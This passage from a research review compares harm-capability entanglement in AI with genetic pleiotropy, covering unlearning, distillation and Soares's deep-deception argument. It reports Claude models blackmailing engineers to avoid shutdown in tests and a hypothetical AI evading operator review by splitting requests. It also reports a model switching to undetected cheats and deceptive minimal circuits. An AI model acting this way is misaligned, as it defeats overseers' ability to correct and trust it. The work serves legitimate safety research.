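*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports the same pattern in a Llama model made to forget the *Challenger* disaster by subtraction. The model's accuracy on one group of related questions fell from 44 to 8 per cent, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point. A newer method kept accuracy on those questions at 32 per cent.

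### Orthogonal boundary unlearning

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) proposed protecting these neighbouring uses directly. The paper attributes their overlap with harmful uses to three causes. First, both kinds of request use the same technical words and sentence patterns. Second, the early and middle layers build general concepts from those words, and harmful and benign requests diverge mainly in later layers. Third, superposition makes unrelated features share neurons. The paper takes these causes largely from earlier research and does not measure how much each contributes.

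The method starts with benign questions that closely match harmful ones. A layer multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W, so an update ΔW changes the layer's output by ΔWh. Ronchetti records the inputs that the benign questions produce and finds the directions that hold 95 per cent of their total squared length. With those directions as the columns of a matrix V, the method replaces the update with

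ΔW(I − VVᵀ)

The term in brackets removes the part of any input that lies along the protected directions. Suppose the first axis is protected, a benign question produces the input (1, 0), and a harmful one produces (0.8, 0.6). The term reduces these to (0, 0) and (0, 0.6), so the update has no effect on the benign question and can act on the harmful one only through its second component. This protection is exact for inputs along the protected directions, however large the update, whereas gradient projection protects a capability only to first order.

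Ronchetti trained adapters within this constraint to do worse on hazardous cybersecurity text, changing only the last quarter of the layers. The protected directions filled about 8 per cent of the available dimensions in those layers. That share depends on how much a developer wants to protect. In another part of the network, it grew from 4 per cent with 10 benign questions to 27 per cent with 500.

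The results varied greatly between models. Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent, while Gemma-3-4B's fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 per cent. SmolLM3-3B had complied with nearly every harmful request and continued to do so. Ronchetti suggests that the method pushes a model towards refusals it has already learned, which would explain why it failed on a model that almost never refused.

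Qwen and Gemma still answered every benign question in the test, but the score doesn't measure whether their answers were correct. The method also left most of the hazardous knowledge in place. Qwen's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 per cent. Granite-4.2-3B's accuracy fell further, from 38 to 28 per cent, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52 to 32 per cent.

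Qwen's accuracy did not recover during 100 steps of further training, which the paper reports as resistance to relearning. But unlearning had lowered accuracy by only about 1.2 percentage points, or 23 of 1,987 questions, so there was very little to recover, and Ronchetti acknowledges this narrow margin. An adapter trained without the projection did recover, but it was better at resisting attacks that placed harmless examples before a harmful request. It complied less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 16 per cent for the projected version.

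Ronchetti did not compare the method with RMU or other established methods. The closest independent evidence is Diamant and colleagues' test of OrthoGrad, an earlier method that makes its forgetting updates orthogonal to the gradients of retain examples. On Llama-3-8B, OrthoGrad cut accuracy on hazardous biology from 69 to 27 per cent, but adversarial prompts raised it back to 62 per cent. Accuracy on the safe neighbouring questions fell to 38 per cent. This shows that an orthogonal update can still damage useful knowledge and leave the harmful knowledge recoverable, but it does not refute Ronchetti's results, because OrthoGrad protects different directions.

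### Making the removal last

Unlearning often doesn't last, even when nobody tries to reverse it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid it. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (*Distance Is Not Enough*, 2026) found that further training on harmless data alone can bring back the forgotten material.

One argument is that whether unlearning lasts depends more on which weights it changes than on how far it moves them. The gradient for a weight in a linear layer is proportional to the input that reaches it. If harmful examples activate that input and harmless examples do not, later training on harmless data leaves the weight almost unchanged, so the unlearning lasts. This protection weakens if someone trains on harmful examples, which activate the input again.

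Chen and colleagues scored each unlearned model by how well its changes fitted this pattern. Across 30 models, the score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with how much forgotten material came back, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. They also built a pruning method on the same principle. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it cut accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 58 to 43 per cent, and harmless training afterwards did not raise it. RMU cut accuracy only to 48 per cent, and the same training raised it to 55.

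The sturdier method removed much more general knowledge, lowering MMLU scores by 12 points, compared with less than one point for RMU. The loss may not always be so large. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports less recovery of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, with MMLU scores about as good as those of the methods it builds on.

### Teaching a fresh student

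Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing model, the teacher, without reusing its weights. If the teacher has unlearned the harmful side effect, training on its outputs does little to push the student to learn it. In the toy example, training a student to copy an output of zero does not push it to store k = 1.

Lee and colleagues trained models to unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division, and then distilled each one into a student network with random initial weights. The students kept the wanted abilities. When retrained on the unwanted ones, they relearned them much more slowly than the models they were distilled from, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained from scratch on filtered data.

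The teacher's quality limited how well the student resisted relearning. In the arithmetic test, the best teacher scored 80 per cent on addition and subtraction and 1.3 per cent on the operations it was meant to forget. A teacher made with RMU scored 62 per cent and 6.8 per cent, and its student resisted relearning less well.

Training a student from scratch takes a great deal of computation. To reduce it, the team damaged the unlearned model and then repaired it by distillation:

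θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model disappears. A larger α slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It needed labels on only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

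These figures come from small models and artificial tasks. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired this model too little, because they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as was used in its original training.

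Distillation can also pass on traits that do not appear in the training text, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student on number sequences the teacher had written, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and for none with male names. Checking every training example could therefore fail to reveal a conditional trigger.

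They found that skills can transfer as well. A teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated questions, and training on those answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27 to 60 per cent, compared with the teacher's 95 per cent. A harder skill, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, transferred only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. Training on the text alone taught the student only the answer format. This matters for unlearning because Lee and colleagues' method also trains on probabilities.

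In all these experiments, the teacher and student began as copies of the same model. Dubiński and colleagues note that in the original work on subliminal learning, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models. A student with fresh random weights should therefore be safer than a partly damaged copy of the teacher, although the copy needs less computation because it keeps some of the old weights. None of this work tested whether a harm that a teacher has unlearned can pass to a student through subliminal learning.

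Developers may be able to remove inherited traits after training. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, trained student models on several datasets from one teacher and compared the weight changes. The changes linked to the hidden trait were consistent across datasets, while those linked to particular tasks varied. The team could therefore find the trait's direction without knowing what the trait was, and projecting it out barely affected task performance. They tested the method on animal preferences, which are much simpler than a dangerous skill.

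### What removal costs in useful ability

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the general ability a model loses in alignment training. Unlearning causes a similar loss. The table compares percentage accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions with percentage accuracy on MMLU. A model that guessed would score about 25 on the hazardous questions.

| Method and model | Hazardous questions, before and after | After an attempt at recovery | MMLU, before and after |
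|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Llama-3-8B (biology) | 69 → 25 | 28 | 60 → 40 |
| OrthoGrad, Llama-3-8B (biology) | 69 → 27 | 62 | 60 → 54 |
| RMU, Qwen2.5-14B (cybersecurity) | 58 → 48 | 55 | 79 → 78 |
| Chen and colleagues' pruning, Qwen2.5-14B (cybersecurity) | 58 → 43 | 42 | 79 → 67 |
| Ronchetti's adapter, Qwen3.5-4B (cybersecurity) | 49 → 48 | No recovery | 74 → 73 |
| Ronchetti's adapter, Granite-4.2-3B (cybersecurity) | 38 → 28 | Not reported | 52 → 32 |

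The recovery attempts used adversarial prompts in the first two rows and further training in the next three. No method in this table achieved a large and lasting drop in hazardous knowledge without a large drop in MMLU. Diamant and colleagues report an exception outside the table. On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on hazardous biology from 66 to 32 per cent, prompts recovered it only to 36, and MMLU fell by one point. But accuracy on the safe neighbouring questions also fell, from 98 to 47 per cent.

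Training a model to prefer better answers usually has smaller side effects, and developers can reduce them further by choosing the examples. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, studied training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, they measured how much more likely the original model was to produce the preferred answer than the rejected one, averaged per token. Training changes the weights but teaches little when the model already strongly favours the preferred answer, and it has to overturn something deeply learned when the model strongly favours the rejected one.

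Training on the pairs with the smallest differences lowered general ability by 0.08 points, while training on a riskier group lowered it by 0.84 points. Both improved the model's preferences by 3.33 points. Pairs with answers of similar length also tended to lower general ability less. Kim and colleagues found that forgetting did not rise steadily with an example's resemblance to general training data, although they had expected more similar examples to interfere more with general ability. Sun and colleagues' projection method reduces this loss of general ability by changing the training steps instead of the data.

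### Which alignment training carries over

A developer can also try to replace a harmful tendency with a better one, which helps only if the new behaviour carries over to situations outside the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional test scenarios, the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of conversations and included almost no examples of a model acting on its own with tools. They think that in such situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

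Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A larger dataset of this kind, with about 85 million tokens, brought it to about 1 per cent.

A very different dataset, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice, worked equally well with only 3 million tokens. This result depended on the quality of the answers. The misbehaviour rate rose to 19 per cent when the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

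Training on the advice also improved behaviour more widely, and the resulting model did best overall in a separate automated audit. Training on scenarios like the tests lowered the test scores but didn't improve results on held-out audits. It can make matters worse for developers, because it removes a warning sign and leaves most of the problem.

Training on documents can also change a model's behaviour, even when the documents contain no example conversations. Training on texts about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that such documents also affect what a model learns later. Two models given identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they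 should behave.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, and that the two kinds of training strengthened each other's effects. But the reinforcement learning was meant to make the model harmless, so it was a much easier test than training that rewards harm. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

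## What if the harm follows from the capability itself?

When a harm is one use of a skill, developers can't remove it by separating shared weights, because the skill alone can produce it. This is the counterpart of vertical pleiotropy. Developers may still be able to stop a model from causing the harm in pursuit of its own task by changing what it aims to do, but that wouldn't stop other people from misusing what it knows.

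### Why penalising deception may fail

The best-known argument of this kind is *Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023), which argues that developers cannot make a highly capable AI honest just by penalising deception during training.

His first premise is that an AI working on a task will sometimes get further if its operators misunderstand what it is doing, for example because they would otherwise delay or stop it. Soares calls this "a fact about the world rather than the AI". Training the AI to avoid deceptive thoughts doesn't make the premise false.

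The second premise is that a general problem-solver is good at finding and using facts that help with its task. In a companion piece, *Truth and Advantage* (2023), Soares imagines trying to stop an AI from learning that the Earth is round. Training a weak system on flat-earth texts might be enough. A stronger one would know trigonometry, how shadows fall, and where Alexandria and Syene are. From these it could work out the Earth's circumference, as Eratosthenes did. Developers cannot train away trigonometry without ruining the AI's usefulness.

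The third premise is that training against deception blocks only the forms it covers. The AI keeps general methods, such as simplifying a problem or restating it in other terms, because it needs them for honest work. A new combination of these methods, not covered by any training example, may gain the same advantage as the blocked forms. Gradient descent builds up each method gradually, but on honest tasks, so developers may see no mild deception to correct before the first serious case.

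Soares concludes that an AI may seem honest while it is weak and become deceptive as it grows more capable. He says that solving this problem requires a much better understanding of how the AI thinks than most people expect, but he does not claim that it is impossible.

### The laboratory story

Soares illustrates the argument with a story he calls fanciful. An AI designs experiments for a biology laboratory run by people. Training has given it internal mechanisms that shut down any line of thought leading towards deception. It prepares its longest set of instructions yet, then checks what could go wrong.

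The AI's records show that long instructions cause disproportionately long delays. This happens because operators stop to inspect long instructions and sometimes reject them. But the developers left the rejected cases out of the AI's training and memory so that it would not learn to resist interruption. From the delays alone, the AI estimates a more than 1 per cent chance that its message will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

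The AI's training blocks it from thinking about the inspections, so it treats the delays as an unexplained fault. When its attempts to investigate keep stalling, it tries a method that has worked on other problems, which is to restate the situation abstractly. It draws up a graph, a set of points joined by weighted links, in which some points represent operators and the weights represent how carefully each one checks. The solution it finds by brute-force search is to wait for a particular weekday and first send about a dozen much smaller requests.

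The plan gets around the operators' review, but the AI never had a thought that its internal mechanisms detected as deceptive. Those mechanisms had never operated on graphs, and extending them to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or plan routes through a network. Soares doesn't expect real systems to fail in this particular way, but he claims that any set of methods powerful enough for such work can combine in ways its developers did not foresee. In an extreme case, the AI might write a second AI to do the job and leave out its own safeguards. A detector for deceptive thoughts might miss this, because leaving out the safeguards is not itself deceptive.

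A rough calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose there are n ways to gain the advantage, and training blocks each one independently with a probability of 0.99. The chance that at least one stays open is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If training blocks each of n ways of causing harm with an independent probability of 0.99, the chance that at least one remains is about 10 per cent for 10 ways, 63 per cent for 100 and more than 99 per cent for 500. A more capable system can find more ways, so the same training protects less. But if training instead has a 0.99 probability of teaching one general rule that covers all of them, the risk stays at 1 per cent however large n becomes. Much of the disagreement with Soares is about whether training can teach such a rule.

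### Deception without deceptive thoughts

Something similar has happened in a system that did no thinking. In *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, Jose (2023) retells a story about the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who in 2000 was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated. Ofria wanted to limit how fast they multiplied, so after each mutation he measured the new organism's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

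The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment, stop copying there, and resume after release. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up at random, so some passed by chance. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and eliminating any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The organisms had no deceptive thoughts, so searching for such thoughts could not have found this problem. Jose argues that an AI could come to deceive people in a similar way. If developers penalise deceptive thoughts but the task still rewards misleading people, the AI may try different strategies until it settles on one that misleads them, without planning to.

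Ofria's last method worked because organisms could no longer pass the test and then multiply faster afterwards. Jose doubts that developers can protect themselves from advanced AI just by watching for harm and shutting the system down, because they might notice the harm too late.

Ward and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in a language model. When they penalised the detected cheats, the model switched to an undetected one. But gradient routing almost eliminated both kinds of cheating, so the skill did not make cheating unavoidable.

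### Can training give the AI a different aim?

Soares describes three ways to keep a capable AI honest. Developers could give it goals that deception would not help it achieve, keep it from noticing that deception is useful, or stop it from acting on what it notices. He thinks the first would require solving the whole alignment problem.

Soares argues that it is hard to keep an AI ignorant because facts are connected and a capable system can infer a missing one from others. The model that began to call itself Hitler after training on 90 harmless personal facts is a small example of such inference. Soares expects it to be about as hard to stop an AI from using what it knows, since it may see the same opportunity in a form that its training does not cover. He compares this to Paul Tibbets, who was able to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima even though few people could bring themselves to kill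 a hundred thousand people one by one.

Critics reply that the AI in the laboratory story uses all its intelligence to finish the experiments, and is honest only by reflex. If it also had a strong goal of being honest, it would use the same intelligence to check whether a plan might mislead its operators, even a plan written as a graph. Greater capability would then make it better at avoiding deception. Jose also favours this approach, but thinks it will be difficult because only a small share of possible models have the right goals.

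An AI with two conflicting goals doesn't have to abandon one of them. Suppose it divides its effort between the task, which gets a share x, and honesty, which gets 1 − x. If it maximises x + 0.9(1 − x), it puts all its effort into the task. If it maximises log x + log(1 − x), it splits its effort equally, and it never drops either goal completely because the total falls without limit as either share approaches zero. A stable balance is therefore possible, but nobody knows how to make training produce one reliably.

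Defenders of Soares's argument answer that "do not deceive" is harder to teach than "build this device", because it rules out a wide range of acts that are hard to define rather than describing a definite result. And since training can only punish the deception that developers detect, the AI may learn to avoid getting caught. It may then come to see its trained reflexes as obstacles.

Another reply is that this argument would also rule out abilities models already have, such as writing poetry, which is hard to define and has vastly many alternatives. Critics also ask why the story includes enough training for the AI to acquire a goal of building things, but not enough honesty training to cover restated problems.

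The defenders respond that mistakes about borderline cases of "poetry" do no harm, while a capable system could exploit mistakes about borderline cases of "deception". This shows that errors about deception matter more, but it doesn't show that training can't make them rare. The defenders also say that more examples won't help if they all come from familiar situations. Anthropic's experiments with Claude give each side some support. Training on scenarios like the tests carried over poorly to other situations, but training on careful ethical advice carried over well.

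Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center raised different objections to a draft of Soares's essay. He said that most people who want to train honest AI plan to teach it to report its internal reasoning accurately, not just to penalise deception. He also asked why the AI in the story would turn to a graph when there might be more ordinary ways around its blocks. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who thought penalties alone might work. He added that training an AI to report its reasoning has a similar weakness, because the AI may understand that reasoning without caring about reporting it.

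Evidence from current models does not settle the dispute. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are better aligned on several measures, such as following their developers' specifications, but the improvement is not enough to match the higher stakes. Some researchers find such progress reassuring. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough.

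If capability alone produced deception, more capable models should be more deceptive. Good behaviour today is only weak evidence against Soares's view, though, because he expects training to work well until a system can find the more abstract ways to deceive. Researchers could test the idea more directly by training a model to avoid one form of deception, then teaching it new problem-solving methods on honest tasks and checking whether deception returns.

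### Does a harmless version exist, and can anyone find it?

Even if developers know which aims they want, a model with those aims and the same skill has to exist, and developers need a way to find it. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) describes a trade-off between checking every possible model, which would find every solution but take far too long, and gradient descent, which is efficient but can miss solutions outside the region it searches. Even a tiny network with 100 weights, each either on or off, has about 10³⁰ variants. At a billion variants a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years.

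Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, used a simplified setting to ask whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, and its size is the number of gates. A daemon, in Christiano's usage, is an agent that arises inside a learned program and performs the task well only because doing so serves its own aims, so it may stop performing well if circumstances change. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use the term mesa-optimisation for cases where a learned model is itself an optimiser.

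He expected that it could not. A daemon has to work out whether to do the task well, and as long as it is doing the task the answer is always yes. A circuit that skipped this reasoning would be smaller. For a task with yes-or-no answers, suppose the circuit's output is

(g AND p) OR (NOT g AND r)

Here p is the correct answer, r is the answer that serves the daemon's aims, and g is the daemon's decision whether to cooperate. If g is 1 for every input in the task, the output always equals p. Removing the four gates in the formula, and every gate used only to compute g or r, leaves a smaller circuit that does the task equally well and can never switch to r. The original circuit was therefore not the smallest.

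This example assumes that p has its own gates. In a real circuit, the useful calculation and the daemon's reasoning might be too tangled to tell apart. The extreme case is cryptographic obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Christiano points out that no efficient procedure can turn an obfuscated daemon into a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. A smaller, harmless circuit might still exist, which would make the bundle separable, but developers who started from the daemon would have no feasible way to reach it.

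Christiano raised obfuscation as an obstacle to a mathematical proof. His argument doesn't show that ordinary training produces networks this tangled. Developers could also train a new network on the old circuit's answers, as Lee and colleagues did with distillation, without understanding the circuit or taking it apart. The new network could still develop harmful aims of its own if training favoured them.

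### A deceptive smallest circuit

The smallest circuit for a task does it with the least computation, which is different from being the program with the shortest description. A program that plays chess by trying every possible sequence of moves can be short but would take an enormous amount of time to run. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) explains why a preference for short programs could favour deception. Many short programs are powerful optimisers with simple aims, and most simple aims differ from what the developers want. A preference for fast programs seemed safer, because a deceptive program has to spend time checking whether it is still in training.

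Hubinger then constructed a case in which the smallest circuit deceives anyway. The circuit must handle a large set of tasks, such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples". A circuit that stored a separate solution for each task would grow with every task, while a general learning procedure would stay the same size. If each stored solution took 50 gates and the learning procedure took 10,000, the learning procedure would be smaller for any set of more than 200 tasks.

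He assumes that the smallest circuit that reaches some average score B on the tasks works by learning, meaning that for each task it searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then follows it. He also assumes that on at least one task, this search finds a deceptive policy.

Hubinger combines the tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of the N originals at random and then follows its rules and rewards. A circuit π has this expected score on the combined task:

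V(π) = [V₁(π) + V₂(π) + … + V_N(π)] / N

This is the circuit's average score on the original tasks. The smallest circuit that reaches B on the combined task is therefore the same learning circuit. It deceives when it draws the task with the deceptive policy, so the smallest circuit for the combined task is deceptive.

The construction works because only the whole circuit has to be small, and the search inside it may select policies by other criteria, such as simplicity. Hubinger suggests looking for an objective that would also restrict the inner search to small circuits, but he does not know of one.

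The result depends heavily on the two assumptions. One reader pointed out that the proof uses nothing specific to deception and would work for any behaviour that the learning circuit shows on one of the tasks. Another asked why the smallest circuit would not contain the good policies directly, since the pressure that removes unnecessary deception should also remove unnecessary search. Hubinger answered that, with enough tasks, storing the solutions would require too large a circuit. For example, the fastest way to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function is probably a procedure like gradient descent. His construction gives reason to doubt that small size guarantees honesty, but it does not show how common deceptive circuits are.

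Hubinger also warns that the example does not carry over directly to real machine-learning systems. Gradient descent doesn't look for the smallest circuit. A standard language model performs about the same number of operations for each token whatever its weights are, so dropping a useless line of reasoning saves no computation. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) argues that a network with a fixed budget of computation and memory is unlikely to learn an internal search, because search uses that budget inefficiently. If so, Hubinger's learning circuit is less likely to arise in practice.

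But this objection also weakens Christiano's reason for optimism. If unused reasoning doesn't make the model perform worse, training puts little pressure on the model to lose it. Training tends to favour weights with a small norm, but in Soligo and colleagues' experiments this seemed to favour the broadly harmful solution. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer also have no fixed amount of computation for the whole answer, so they can carry out a search in the text.

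### Changing the aim and keeping the skill

The test for vertical pleiotropy holds the first trait fixed. For a model, the useful version is to keep the skill fixed and change the aim. In the simplest case,

H = m × k

Suppose H = km, where H is the amount of harm, k is the model's skill at planning, and m measures how far deceiving people would advance its aim. Doubling the skill doubles the harm when m is 1, but no amount of skill produces harm when m is 0. Researchers who studied only models with the same aim, one that deception advances, would find that harm always rose with skill, and might wrongly conclude that the two can't be separated.

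Researchers could run part of this test without changing the model's weights. They could give the model two versions of a task, one where the operators would block an honest attempt and one where they would allow it. If the model misleads the operators only in the first version, deception is a means to an end. To find out whether training can change the aim, researchers would need to train copies of the model towards different aims, confirm that the copies plan equally well, and compare how often they deceive.

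The experiments that presented insecure code as teaching material come close to this comparison, because they changed the apparent aim but not the code. Some of the broad misalignment returned when a prompt mentioned preparing a class, so changing the aim may prevent misalignment in some contexts but not in others.

It may be difficult to bring m down to zero. Jose expects deception to be useful for many tasks, if only because it lets the AI avoid slow manual checks. Developers can reduce that advantage without retraining the model. For example, they could speed up their reviews so that an honest request takes little time, much as Ofria changed his organisms' environment.

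### Knowledge that other people can misuse

Changing a model's aims does not prevent every harm that follows from its skills. Suppose a model is good at finding security flaws. If it breaks into someone's computer to finish a task, the harm comes from its disposition, and changing its aims could prevent it. But if a thief claims to own a system and asks the model to find its flaws, even a model with good aims may help, and the resulting harm comes from the model's knowledge and the thief's intentions.

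The two kinds of harm respond differently to the same remedies:

| Harm | If developers change the aim and keep the knowledge | If developers remove the knowledge and keep the aim |
|---|---|---|
| The model misleads its operators to avoid a delay | The harm should stop if deception no longer serves the aim | The harm may return if the model works out what it has lost |
| A user obtains instructions for making a toxin | The harm continues if the user hides the purpose or removes the model's refusals | The harm decreases, but so may useful answers on related subjects |

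Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves its dangerous knowledge in place and teaches it to withhold that knowledge. This protects against people who state their purpose openly and cannot alter the model. It offers little protection once someone has the weights, because a small amount of fine-tuning can undo the training.

Removing knowledge is most practical when few other tasks require it, as with the exact recipe for a toxin. Experiments on unlearning dual-use knowledge show that removal quickly damages useful answers when they rely on the same facts as harmful ones. Knowledge of how people form false beliefs is even harder to remove, because a model also needs it to teach, negotiate and recognise fraud.

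Soares's point about connected facts applies here too. A sufficiently capable model might work out a deleted recipe from general chemistry. Developers would then have to either remove the chemistry as well or control who can use the model and for what. Roland and colleagues' separate modules offer one way to control access.

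## Where does the comparison with pleiotropy hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison with pleiotropy works best for a single small step, where nearly the same formula describes how selection for one trait changes another and how training on one behaviour changes another. Over longer periods the two processes differ more, mostly in ways that make it easier for developers than for natural selection to separate a harm from a capability.

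### One step in each process

In the breeder's equation, selection on one trait changes another through their genetic covariance. The gradient rule leads to a similar equation for a network. Let z₁, z₂ and so on measure the network's behaviours, and suppose the training objective depends only on those measures. The objective here is a score that training raises, such as the loss with its sign reversed. Then:

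Selection: Δzᵢ = Σⱼ Gᵢⱼβⱼ

Gradient descent: Δzᵢ ≈ η Σⱼ Kᵢⱼβⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = ∇zᵢ·∇zⱼ

| Part of the formula | In a population | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| βⱼ | How steeply fitness rises with trait j | How steeply the objective rises with behaviour j |
| Diagonal entries of G or K | Heritable variance of each trait | Squared length of each behaviour's gradient |
| Other entries of G or K | Covariance of two traits | Dot product of two behaviours' gradients |
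| Why the entries change | Selection, mutation and chance alter the variation | Training alters the gradients |

Suppose a capability has the gradient (1, 0) and a harm has the gradient (0.8, 0.6). K is then [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], the same as G in the earlier breeding example. If training rewards the capability with a strength of 1 and opposes the harm with a strength of 0.5, a step with η = 0.1 raises the capability by 0.06 and the harm by 0.03. The population in that example responded in the same proportions.

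Holding the second trait constant also reduces progress on the first by the same proportion in both cases. The breeder who did this got a response of 0.36 in the first trait, compared with 1 when there was no selection on the second. A developer who projects the training step to protect one measure keeps 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, of the progress on the other.

The entries in the two tables have different origins, however. Suppose two traits depend on two statistically independent genes. The covariance of the traits is then the sum, over both genes, of the gene's variance times its effects on the two traits. Suppose also that the two genes' effects are (1, 0) on one trait and (0.8, 0.6) on the other. If the first gene has a variance of 1 and the second doesn't vary in the population, the traits have variances of 1 and 0.64 and a covariance of 0.8. Their correlation is therefore exactly 1, and selection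 can't separate them until a mutation supplies variation in the second gene. Gradient descent in effect gives every weight a variance of 1, so a network with the same gradients can start to separate them on the next step.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, treats both processes as cases of one rule:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here f is the slope of performance, M is a matrix that rescales the step, b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In a population, M is the covariance matrix that natural processes have produced. In training, developers choose M, for example by using Adam. They can also choose a projection that sets the overlap with a protected capability to zero.

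Frank derives the rule from an accounting identity for how an average changes, and describes it as a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis. Almost any learning procedure fits it. Because populations and networks share this form, the same first-order arithmetic can be used for both, but this does not show that they behave alike over thousands of steps.

### Correlation and separability

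In both fields, the overlap between two traits is a poor guide to whether they can be separated. In the butterfly experiment, the genetic correlations between eyespots were similar for size and colour, but selection separated only the sizes. In the made-up networks, the gradients for capability and harm directly opposed each other at the end of cases A, C and D, although only case A lacks a harmless variant. The butterfly result is weaker evidence because the true correlation for colour may be much higher than the estimate.

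The two cases are alike because G describes the variation in the current population and K describes the slopes at the current weights, so neither contains information about more distant variants. A developer who measures a large overlap should expect slow progress at first, but has no reason yet to conclude that the side effect and the capability are inseparable.

### Why separated traits drift back together

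Selected flies lost most of a change in wing proportions after selection stopped. Similarly, a model that gave bad advice only about medicine became broadly misaligned when researchers removed the penalty that had kept it narrow. In each case one pressure ended and another continued. A simple equation for the distance x from the original state is

dx/dt = a − rx

where a is the pressure that someone applies and r is the strength of the pull back. While a lasts, x settles at a/r. Without it, x shrinks to zero if r is positive and stays where it is if r is zero.

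In the flies, the pull probably came from hidden fitness costs of the selected alleles, whereas in the model it came from the training loss, which was lower for the broad solution.

Changes do not always revert. In other fly lines, a change in average vein length lasted through 16 generations without selection. The effect of Anthropic's training on ethical reasoning also lasted through later reinforcement learning. Whether a change reverts depends on whether the remaining pressure opposes it.

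A wild population is always under some selection, but a model's weights stay fixed when nobody trains it. The separation between a capability and its side effect is therefore at risk during the next round of fine-tuning. To find out whether it will last, developers need to put the model through the kind of training it will later receive.

### Spare genes and spare parameters

Gene duplication and extra network capacity both reduce conflict by letting separate parts do separate jobs. Examples are the leaf-eating monkey's duplicated enzyme gene and the wider hidden layers in Wu and colleagues' small networks.

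But the monkey needed both functions, whereas a developer wants to keep one behaviour and remove the other. Extra capacity helps only if the capability comes to depend on weights that the harm doesn't need, so that the developer can then remove the harm. Extra capacity can also preserve the harm, since a larger network has more room for rare behaviours. Gradient routing is closer to what a developer needs, because it reserves the extra weights for the harm and then deletes them.

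### Random mutations and directed steps

Gradient descent computes a useful direction of change for every weight at once. Mutations arise whether or not they help, and selection can only choose among those that occur. Researchers can test part of this difference by training language models with random mutations instead of gradient descent.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did so with a method called evolution strategies. In each round they made 30 altered copies of a model by adding random noise to all its weights, and scored every copy on the task. They then moved the original model towards the noise that had scored well:

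θ′ = θ + (α/N) Σ Rₙεₙ

Here N is the number of copies, εₙ is the noise added to copy n, Rₙ is that copy's score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, and α sets the step size. On arithmetic puzzles, this method raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 10 to 60.5 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for the best gradient-based reinforcement learning method tested. Random mutation can therefore improve a network with billions of weights.

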